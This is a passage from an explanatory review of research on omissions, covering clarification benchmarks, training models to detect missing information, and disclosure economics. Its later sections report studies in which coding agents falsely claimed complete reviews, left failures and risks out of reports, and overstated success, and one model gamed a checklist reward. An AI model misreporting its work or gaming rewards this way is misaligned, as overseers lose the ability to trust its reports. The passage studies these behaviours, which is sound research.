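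The table gives results for the online-tool tasks, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked. In the "can ask" column, the agent could question a simulated user who knew the deleted facts.

| Model | Full instructions | Facts deleted, can't ask | Facts deleted, can ask | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
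| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The first three models score 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks those models had completed, so they would probably fail a few if they tried the tasks again, even with nothing deleted. The improvement from asking doesn't have this problem and is large for every model.

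GPT-5.2's high rate of asking questions is less impressive than it looks, because it also asked when agents could finish the task without help. Twenty of the 100 altered tasks were benign in this way, and GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all its attempts, so its false-alarm rate on the benign tasks must have been at least 85%.

Rarely asking is not always a fault, because agents repairing software can sometimes work out the missing detail from the code. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing from it, but its 79% success rate without asking was the best of any model. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

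How often a model asks also depends on the prompt. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they told it the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 and still got about two-thirds of the benefit. In another experiment, replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" sometimes caused more trouble than deleting it, because agents confidently assumed a meaning for the phrase.

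### Gaps that don't get in the way

An agent that doesn't know which file to edit will eventually get stuck, but one that doesn't know about a rule can carry on to the end. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these cases using 48 tasks. Each task has a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which data source to use, and the constraints are rules about what the agent may do or look at. Five models, each running in four agent programs, made 20,160 attempts. An attempt succeeds if the agent finishes the original task and obeys the original rules, including any that the researchers had removed.

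| Version of the task | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full instructions, and none of those attempts was acceptable. Agents can't be expected to follow rules they haven't been given, but they could have asked whether they were allowed to open a protected file, and few did. The published estimates imply that agents asked a question in at least 24% of attempts when the goal was missing, and in roughly 10% at most when the constraints were missing.

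Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For the last column, if an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result of that attempt with the same system's average on the full version. This generously assumes that one question would recover everything missing, but the success rate with missing constraints still barely changes.

Models' success with complete instructions poorly predicted their success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the full tasks but the lowest across the six incomplete versions, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest success rate on the incomplete versions, at 24.8%.

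### From requests to reports

Most omissions in documents resemble the missing constraints, because the text reads well without them. A loan offer, for example, still reads well if it leaves out the early-repayment fee. Pu and colleagues could show that a fact mattered because agents failed at a task without it, but a report usually has no task attached that could be used to test this.

A reader can sometimes supply a question that depends on the missing information. She could give a model the loan offer and ask what it would cost to repay the loan after two years. For the machine-learning paper, she could ask how many points the new method added, which is a subtraction with one number missing, like the problem about Janet's eggs. Even the older models did well on such problems. None of these studies tried this on documents, though, and the results on guessing suggest that the model may make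 up a plausible fee. She should therefore ask it to quote the sentence that each figure comes from.

This works less well for the warehouse plan, because only a reader who had already thought of fire would ask about it. A broader task, such as estimating the warehouse's largest possible loss, might lead a model to notice that the plan omits fire, or the model might base its estimate on theft and flooding alone.

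Reports also lack the list of possible questions that made QuestBench easy to score, and there may be no single right answer. Rao and Daumé III's experts agreed on which questions were reasonable but not on which was best. Similarly, doctors and models often named different main omissions in the same chatbot answer. A test of document review should therefore give credit for identifying any of several valid omissions.

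The formula also accounts for the chance that the document's author won't reply. Suppose the loan offer has a usefulness of 0.3 to the borrower, and knowing the fee would raise it to 0.9, but the bank answers such questions only 10% of the time. The question then has a value of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. A question about the branch's opening hours, which the bank always answers and which raises the usefulness to 0.4, would rank higher. That ranking makes sense for someone who can send only one email, but a reviewer listing what the offer leaves out should rank each gap by how useful the missing fact would be if known.

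## Can models be trained to notice what is missing?

Most of the models described so far were prompted to find omissions but not specially trained to do so. To train a model for this task, a developer needs thousands of incomplete documents and a record of what each one lacks. The easiest way to get both is to delete something from each of thousands of complete documents.

### The deletion recipe

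Suppose one line of a bank's loan offer says the borrower may repay early for a fee of 1% of the balance. The developer deletes the line and keeps it as the answer. The model reads only the shortened offer and writes a review, and a judge checks whether the review mentions the early-repayment fee. If it does, the model earns a reward, and training makes similar reviews more likely. The developer also mixes in untouched offers, for which the right review reports no gap.

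Developers already use parts of this recipe. *MetricX-24* (2024) describes a Google system that scores translations. Its developers removed a sentence from some translations, labelled these as bad, and added correct translations labelled as perfect. *Mind the Gap* (2025) comes closer to reviewing a document without a source text to compare it with. The researchers removed steps from worked maths solutions and trained a model to find each gap and write the missing step.

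If the fee is deleted from the loan offer but the next sentence still begins "This fee", the model may learn to look for broken references rather than missing information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) therefore prompts a model to delete a critical detail and smooth over the surrounding text. The developer also has to remove any remaining trace of the fee and start from complete offers, because otherwise the model being trained would lose points for noticing a real omission in an "untouched" offer.

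The penalty for false alarms largely determines what the model learns. Suppose it earns 1 point for naming a deleted item, loses $c$ points for reporting a gap in a complete document, and scores 0 otherwise. The table shows the total score of four invented policies on 100 incomplete and 100 complete documents.

| Policy | Right reports / false alarms | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=3$ | $c=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
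| Always report a gap | 100 / 100 | **100** | 0 | −200 | −2,400 |
| Report when fairly sure | 80 / 20 | 80 | **60** | 20 | −420 |
| Report when almost certain | 40 / 2 | 40 | 38 | **34** | −10 |
| Never report a gap | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With no penalty, the best policy is to complain about every document, and with a very large one it is to say nothing. In general, if the model thinks a particular item is missing with probability $p$, reporting it is worth $p-c(1-p)$ points on average. It should report the item when

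$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3.

The share of training documents that have gaps matters as much as the penalty. If every training document has a gap, the model never raises a false alarm, so always reporting a gap scores best whatever the penalty. If half the training documents have gaps but only one in ten real documents does, the model will report too much in use. With a penalty of 1, the "fairly sure" policy was the best in training, but on 1,000 real documents it would make 80 right reports and 180 false ones, for a score of −100, while the more cautious policy would score 22.

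A model that always reports an omission scores 100 only if it names the right item every time, which is easy if the developer always deletes the fee. Deleting different items prevents this shortcut.

The right penalty for false alarms depends on how many the reader will tolerate. *Automatic Detection of Omissions in Translations*, a paper from 1996, modelled a translator who stops checking after three false alarms in a row. Using the paper's program, such a translator would find more than 90% of missing paragraphs but only a little over half of missing sentences.

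Five of the studies below use the same kind of reinforcement learning, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same input, and training compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If two of eight reviews of the warehouse plan mention fire, training makes reviews like those two more likely. If none does, all eight get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that plan. This method can make a model mention fire more often if it already does so sometimes, but a model that never mentions fire needs something else, such as examples written by people.

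### Critics that learned from people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI collected more than 6,000 questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of a short text. Labellers wrote criticisms of the summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned models to imitate these criticisms.

Some of these criticisms concern omissions. In one example, a model summarized the setting of a story about a quiet, hard-working king as a medieval kingdom. The story's last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve", and the criticism was that the summary should mention a video game.

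People who could see the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When someone had written a summary to mislead them, they found the intended flaw 50% more often. Both figures include false statements as well as omissions, so we can't tell how much the model helped with omissions.

The model wrote a criticism whenever the researchers asked for one, even if the summary was perfect, so they also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any flaw. Their measurements suggested that even large models could recognise a bad answer using knowledge that they did not put into a criticism. Models that had to ask for missing facts showed a similar gap between noticing that something was missing and saying what it was.

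In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, a later OpenAI model that reviews computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three tries. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

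Knowing the bug made the critiques easier to rate. On unaltered code, the programmers agreed less about which critique was better, and training on those ratings produced worse critics. This is a reason to plant omissions too, since a rater who doesn't know what is missing can't easily tell whether a critique identifies it.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers did, and raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63% of the time. But an inserted bug is an error of commission, and CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quoted passage of code. It can quote a faulty security check, but if the check is missing, it has to comment on a nearby line.

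The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques tended to include more real problems but also more false ones, so the researchers added an adjustable bonus for the number of passages a critique highlights. Raising the bonus has much the same effect as lowering $c$ in the table.

### Training models to ask before they answer

Most of the recent training work concerns incomplete requests, where the user's answer can show whether the model's question was useful. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench and an accompanying training method. A model removed or blurred crucial details in maths and medical questions and listed what it had changed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. Another model played the user and revealed a detail only when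 asked for it.

The same model also assigned the rewards:

| What the trained model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the listed details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn: answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last turn: answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn: is still asking | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues used these rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On 400 test questions, the share of answers it gave after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Prompting the original model to ask for details before answering raised the share to 50.3%. Training also raised accuracy from 33.2% to 61.5%, but part of that gain may not come from asking, because the model's score on medical exam questions with no missing details also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%.

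The training queries all had something missing, so the reward never favoured answering straight away. The effect showed up on a separate set of vague and clear tasks, where the original model answered every clear task directly but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. The published rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight clear tasks. Still, the reward table gives reason to expect a drop when a developer leaves complete examples out of the training data.

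A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) accounted for this in the reward used to train CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions people who report software faults. They first removed different kinds of information from fault reports to see which omissions most reduced an AI agent's performance. Omitting error messages seemed to reduce it most, though the ranking was uncertain.

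CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of its questions that the report doesn't already answer;
- how much the questions differ from one another and from those it asks about other reports;
- the share of questions that the full report could answer;
- how much the requested kind of information mattered in the first experiment.

A set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for later checks. Without this rule, the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the report.

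On 250 incomplete reports, the agent solved 22.4% of tasks with no questions, 35.6% after GPT-5's questions, and 36.8% after CLARITI's. With the full reports, it solved 41.6%. CLARITI beat GPT-5 by only three tasks. Its more convincing improvement is that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers dropped the answerability score, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. They used complete reports only to measure the agent's upper limit, so the results don't show how many needless questions CLARITI would ask about a complete report.

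Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, did include complete inputs. Their training mix had about 60% unanswerable questions and 40% answerable ones. They had noticed that reasoning models often mention a missing fact early, within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then carry on regardless. Their reward, called SURE, penalises the part that comes afterwards:

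$$r=0.5+0.5\times\text{correct}-0.5\times\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified refusal and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions the missing information in sentence 5 and declines to answer after 20 sentences in total, it gets 0.625. If it declines after sentence 6 instead, it gets about 0.92.

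The formula has a loophole, because a model that first mentions the gap in sentence 20 of 20 earns a full point. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the reasoning became shorter and the models mentioned the gap at about the same point or earlier.

Across four models, the share of unanswerable questions that they declined rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A plain length penalty reduced accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding correctness alone also made the models decline more often and reduced accuracy by 2 points, so the main benefit of the special term is shorter reasoning.

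SURE probably changed how the models responded to missing information more than whether they noticed it. A reply of "I don't know" counts as a success, and the prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The training and test questions also came from the same two benchmarks, QuestBench and AbstentionBench.

A document reviewer has to say what is missing, so CIGAsk is more relevant. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward each question according to how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

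$$\text{gain}=\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{reply})-\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{no reply})$$

If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 60%, the gain is about 1.8. If it changes nothing, the gain is zero. This formula scores the user's actual reply, while the formula for the value of a question in the previous section averages over replies the user might give.

In one example, a financial table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount". An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information, and gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

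A second reward teaches the model when to ask. It adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly adds nothing. If the chance that a query is ambiguous is $p$, asking has an expected reward of $0.3p-0.3(1-p)$ and not asking has an expected reward of $-0.3p$, so on this reward alone the model should ask whenever $p$ is above one-third. That threshold stays the same if the developer changes the bonus and the penalties from 0.3 to 0.5.

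The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version asked about 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it never asked. When trained without the second reward, it asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. When trained without the first, it still asked about 76.3% of them, but its answers afterwards were less accurate.

Only about 16% of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so in a typical 1,000 queries the Qwen version would ask 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones. Li and colleagues used the same method to train a version of Google's Gemma, which asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous queries but only 3.1% of clear ones, or 130 useful questions and 26 needless ones per 1,000 queries. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

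| Method | Effect on incomplete inputs | Effect on complete inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AskBench training (Zhao and colleagues) | Got every missing detail: 21% → 68% | Answered directly: 100% → 63% |
| CLARITI (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Tasks solved: 22% with no questions, 37% with its questions | Not tested |
| SURE (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Declined to answer: up 17.5 points | Correct answers: down 3 points |
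| CIGAsk, Qwen version (Li and colleagues) | Asked: 0% → 87% | Asked needlessly: 0% → 26% |

### Learning what belongs in a document

None of these methods trains a model to review a finished document. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) does so without deleting anything. Hospital doctors have long written summaries of patients' stays, and each summary shows which facts in the patient's record the doctor thought worth including.

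The researchers used notes from 5,000 admissions to one academic medical centre, totalling 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence according to whether the doctor's summary reflected it, and a much smaller model learned to predict those labels from the notes alone. To check a new AI-written summary, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's notes and takes the top 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether the summary covers each one, and the system reports any that are missing.

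This is a form of enumerate-then-check in which the expectations come from past documents. Only the listing step involves training, and an ordinary LLM judge still does the checking.

For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed the system's ten top-ranked omissions and ten from a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced which list.

| | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
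|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

This is the best evidence so far that training can help a system find omissions in documents, and the omissions occurred naturally. The trained model's advantage was larger when both clinicians had to agree. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might judge importance better. GPT-5-mini also ranked importance about as well as the trained model on 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled themselves.

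Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they measured precision and not recall. Finding every omission would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. The top 100 sentences contained only about 52% of those that the labels marked as belonging in the summary, so the system may never check some important facts. (Some of the rest may repeat facts in the top 100.)

The clinicians also saw no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how readily they would have confirmed a false omission. They always reviewed ten suggestions, so it is also unknown whether OmitEHR would suggest nothing when a summary was complete. When clinicians rejected a suggestion, it was usually because the fact was unimportant.

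OmitEHR learns doctors' habits, including bad ones. If the hospital's doctors routinely leave patients' living situations out of summaries, the model will learn that this information doesn't belong there.

### Filling in every box

Training can also make a checklist look complete without making it more accurate. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from a chest X-ray. A second model, which wasn't given the X-ray, used the checklist to decide whether a sentence from a radiologist's report was supported. The first model earned a point when that decision matched a label extracted from the report.

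During training, the software recorded a finding as "absent" if the model didn't mention it, so the omission itself wasn't penalized. The untrained model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. The models from three separate training runs averaged 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9.

The checklists did become more useful. On new patients, a simple rule for reading them became 12.6 percentage points better at separating supported from unsupported sentences, and an independent medical model became 11.8 points better. But on another set of patients, the measured improvement depended on how the checker treated blanks. When the researchers replaced blanks with "absent", the improvement rose from 3.8 to 6.0 points for the checker used in training and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 points for the independent one.

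Checkers varied widely in how they interpreted a blank in the checklist. Given a correct sentence such as "No pleural effusion" and a checklist that didn't mention effusion, one model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another 97%. Only the second model treated the checklist as closed, in the sense used for the railway timetable.

In a follow-up, the researchers subtracted a quarter of the share of findings left unmentioned from the score, so a checklist with four blanks lost about 0.08 points. All three new runs listed all 12 findings every time. But the researchers detected no further improvement in separating supported from unsupported sentences, and under the simple rule, false alarms rose by 3.5 points compared with the earlier runs. A model can avoid the penalty by writing "absent" in a box without looking harder at the X-ray.

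This model wrote a checklist rather than reviewing someone else's document, and no radiologist confirmed the labels. But a document reviewer trained to give a verdict on every item could learn the same trick. To prevent this, its reward would have to depend on whether each verdict is right, so someone would again need to know what the document lacks.

### Does the training carry over?

A model trained to review documents is most useful if it can find gaps unlike those it saw in training. There is little evidence that models can do this, and the evidence varies with what changes between training and use.

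Some skills carry over to new subjects. Zhao and colleagues trained their model on maths and medicine, but it also got better at obtaining missing details in graduate-level science questions. CLARITI's training and test reports came from different software projects. In both cases, though, the inputs were short requests from which a model had removed information. There seems to be no published test of a reviewer trained on one type of full-length document, such as loan contracts, and tested on another, such as safety plans.

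Zhao and colleagues also trained a second model to correct false claims in questions, which are commissions. Oddly, when questions had missing details, this model obtained all of them before answering in 80.7% of cases, compared with 67.9% for the model trained on omissions. It also asked needless questions more often (14.1% against 3.0%). Both models may have learned generally to question a request before answering it, and relied on what they already knew to decide what to ask.

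Moving from planted gaps to natural ones is harder, because planted gaps may leave more clues, as the hidden contract clauses did. If somebody deletes the fire section from a warehouse plan, the budget may still include sprinklers, which it probably wouldn't if the author had never thought of fire.

The most direct evidence comes from translation and is discouraging. *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (2022) tested a model trained on artificial omissions and additions, which did well on artificial errors but poorly on real ones. A newer model might do better. CriticGPT, which learned mostly from planted bugs, helped with naturally occurring ones, but those results don't separate missing code from faulty code.

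Studies of software requirements had a related problem. *Using Language Models for Enhancing the Completeness of Natural-language Requirements* (2023) withheld parts of 40 specifications and found that a language model could predict many of the missing terms. But a later article on this work, *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023), says experts would still have to judge whether the model's suggestions were genuine gaps. OmitEHR avoids this problem because its expectations come from real summaries and clinicians judged real omissions, but it covers only one type of document at one hospital.

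The least studied case is a type of gap that isn't on the training list. A developer could test this by deleting fees, dates and baselines from training documents, but never hazards, and then asking the model to review plans with missing hazards. None of the studies described here held back a whole category of omission like this. Ordinary training may even discourage models from reporting unlisted gaps, since a correct report gets no reward and may lose points as a false alarm.

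A general procedure might carry over to new documents better than a memorised list. The automatically written prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* told the judge to list the expected facts first, and training might teach a model to do the same for any document. But a model reading the warehouse plan would have no transcript to list facts from, so it would still have to think of fire on its own.

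## What changes when the author gains by staying silent?

A researcher who deletes the early-repayment fee from a loan offer to train a model has no stake in the fee, but a bank may leave it out because borrowers who saw it would go elsewhere. Economists have studied this kind of self-interested omission since the early 1980s, and their best-known result is that hiding bad news doesn't work under certain conditions.

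### How silence unravels

Suppose five banks offer car loans that differ only in the early-repayment fee, which is 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% of the balance. Each bank knows its own fee and can either publish it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Borrowers want a low fee, and they assume that a silent bank charges the average of all the silent banks' fees.

| Banks still silent | Fee that borrowers expect from a silent bank | Banks that gain by publishing |
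|---|---|---|
| 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 2% | 0% and 1% |
| 2%, 3%, 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 3%, 4% | 3.5% | 3% |
| 4% | 4% | None |

When all five banks are silent, the two cheapest look more expensive than they are, so they publish their fees. This raises the average fee of the banks still silent, which gives the 2% bank a reason to publish, and then the 3% bank. Only the 4% bank stays silent, and borrowers can work out its fee from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. The rounds are only a way to explain it, since in the theory everyone works through the steps in advance.

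Vagueness doesn't help the author either. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classical model, in which the author can make any true statement, however broad. But if a bank advertises a fee of "no more than 3%", borrowers assume the fee is 3%, because the bank would have said 2% if that were true.

The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule treated the share of fee-free lenders who stay silent as fixed. Here that share depends on the borrowers. If borrowers are suspicious of silence, fee-free lenders have a reason to speak, which makes the remaining silence more informative.

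### Why some bad news stays hidden

Publishing usually has a cost, but a small one doesn't stop unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that the cost has to be so high that some authors would rather be taken for the worst type than disclose.

If publishing costs a bank as much as charging an extra 0.6 points would, the result depends on what borrowers expect. If they assume that any silent bank charges 4%, the 3% bank is better off publishing, because 3.6 is less than 4. If they assume 3.5%, it is better off staying silent, and 3.5% is then the correct average for the two silent banks. Both outcomes are stable. If publishing costs more than one point, the 3% bank stays silent whatever borrowers expect.

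Unravelling can also fail because an author may have nothing to disclose, a case the economist Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the common theme of later models, which is that readers don't know how much evidence the author has, and an author who has none can't prove that.

Suppose 50 of 100 warehouses have had a fire inspection, with ten at each score from 1 (worst) to 5, for an average of 3. The other 50 were never inspected and can't prove it, but they would also average 3. If the warehouses that scored 1 or 2 keep quiet, the 70 silent warehouses average 2.57. A warehouse with a 3 therefore gains by publishing its score, while one with a 2 would look worse by publishing. An insurer can work out that 20 of the 70 silent warehouses are hiding a bad score, but not which ones.

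The argument also depends on sceptical readers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. In the loan example, if borrowers expect a silent bank to charge 2.5%, the 3% and 4% banks both gain by staying silent. Their average fee is 3.5%, so borrowers underestimate it by one percentage point. Feedback helped in the laboratory, but someone who takes out a car loan every few years, and may never repay one early, gets very little feedback.

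### What AI agents leave out of their reports

Coding agents are AI systems that read files, edit them and run commands for a programmer, sometimes for hours, and then report on what they did. The programmer may read only that report. Training can give an agent an incentive to leave out failures, even though it has no customers to lose by admitting them. If graders give higher scores to reports that sound complete, reinforcement learning makes such reports more likely.

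In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of billing software. All the files for each job fit within the models' context windows, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. They checked each report against the log of what the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as read if the agent had seen one line that appeared in no other file.

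In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. An LLM judge sorted those runs by whether the agent disclosed the unread files in its report, didn't mention them, or falsely claimed a complete review.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
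| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Between 59% and 96% of each model's incomplete runs were misleading, but the models misled in different ways. When Opus 5 didn't admit a gap, it always claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 usually didn't say whether it had read everything, so a checker that looks only for false statements would miss most of its misleading reports.

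A report that admitted no gap also gave readers very little evidence that the review was complete. Of the 988 such reports, 366 (37%) came from agents that had opened every file, compared with 32% of all runs.

The gaps mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, agents that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%, and agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. These figures pool jobs of different difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole difference.

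The 67.9% isn't an estimate of the rate in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler jobs didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Why a 91% omission rate is mostly ordinary summarising

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,115 everyday sessions recorded by developers. On average, a report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions.

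Most of this follows from the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session would have an omission rate of at least 93%, even if the agent were perfectly candid. By the definition used throughout, an action is an omission only if the report should have included it, and nobody needs a report to list every file the agent opened.

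In the study, agents that changed course abandoned about 28% of the steps they had said they would take. When an agent followed its plan, its report tended to match its actions, but the further it departed from the plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. Someone reading such a report may not realise that the agent did something else.

That pattern held when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. But both measures use the same log. If some actions were missing from the log, an agent would seem to have departed further from its plan and its report would seem less like its actions, which could produce part of the correlation.

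Researchers have to look at particular facts to find out whether reports leave out things that matter. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 37 software repairs in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They extracted facts such as failed attempts and unresolved risks from each agent's log and turned them into 4,799 questions. A model answered 92.7% of the questions correctly when it read the full log, and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports.

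In one session, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed that its change could cause a server error. With certain custom user accounts, someone who changed a password and then opened the site on another device could get an error page instead of being logged out. The developer would presumably have wanted to know about this risk, but the agent's reports did not convey it or give the developer any reason to ask about it.

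Many of the other questions concerned minor details, so the researchers had two models pick out the ones relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the questions both models chose, the gap between log and reports was 36 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 41 points overall. No human supervisors judged which questions were relevant.

### False assurances and missing qualifications

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in 435 reports from the same collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports.

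These are errors of commission, but many mislead the way half-truths do. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then reported that the plugin "should start normally", but the program hung when the user tried it. The report was misleading because it left out a qualification. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the test result and adding that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

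The researchers classified such claims using a separate set of 339 from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 sessions. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had conceded. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated success. The set can't show how common pure omissions are, because users can only challenge claims the agent made.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Both methods start from the report's claims, as an auditor does when vouching, so neither is designed to find a failed test that was left out of the report.

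That limitation becomes more serious if a developer uses the detector for training. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. One agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but it had missed one of them, a chart button. A useful correction would keep the true parts and flag the button. But if the agent loses a point for each false claim and earns nothing for true ones, an empty report gets the best possible score.

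### Ignorance, compression, habit or intent?

An agent may leave out a fact because it never noticed it or because it was keeping the report short. It may also have learned a style of reporting that it uses whatever happens, or it may omit the fact because the reader would object to it. These explanations call for different remedies, and the evidence can distinguish some of them.

Ignorance is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask the agent. Xu and colleagues made copies of agents partway through their work and put the same questions to them. The agents answered 93.6% correctly, so they could supply most of what their reports left out. (The questions may also have reminded them of facts they wouldn't have thought to mention.)

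Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when an agent delegates. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of the agent. Delegation led to more complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading. The main agent may not know which files its subagents skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

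Compression explains part of the gap between logs and reports. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full log rewrite the reports at the same total length. The new versions raised the share of correct answers by about 8 points, a fifth of the 41-point gap, so the original reports could have used their space better. Closing the rest of the gap may require longer reports. Two human annotators also judged that the reports mentioned more than half of the unrecovered information, but without enough detail to answer the question, as one would expect from a short summary.

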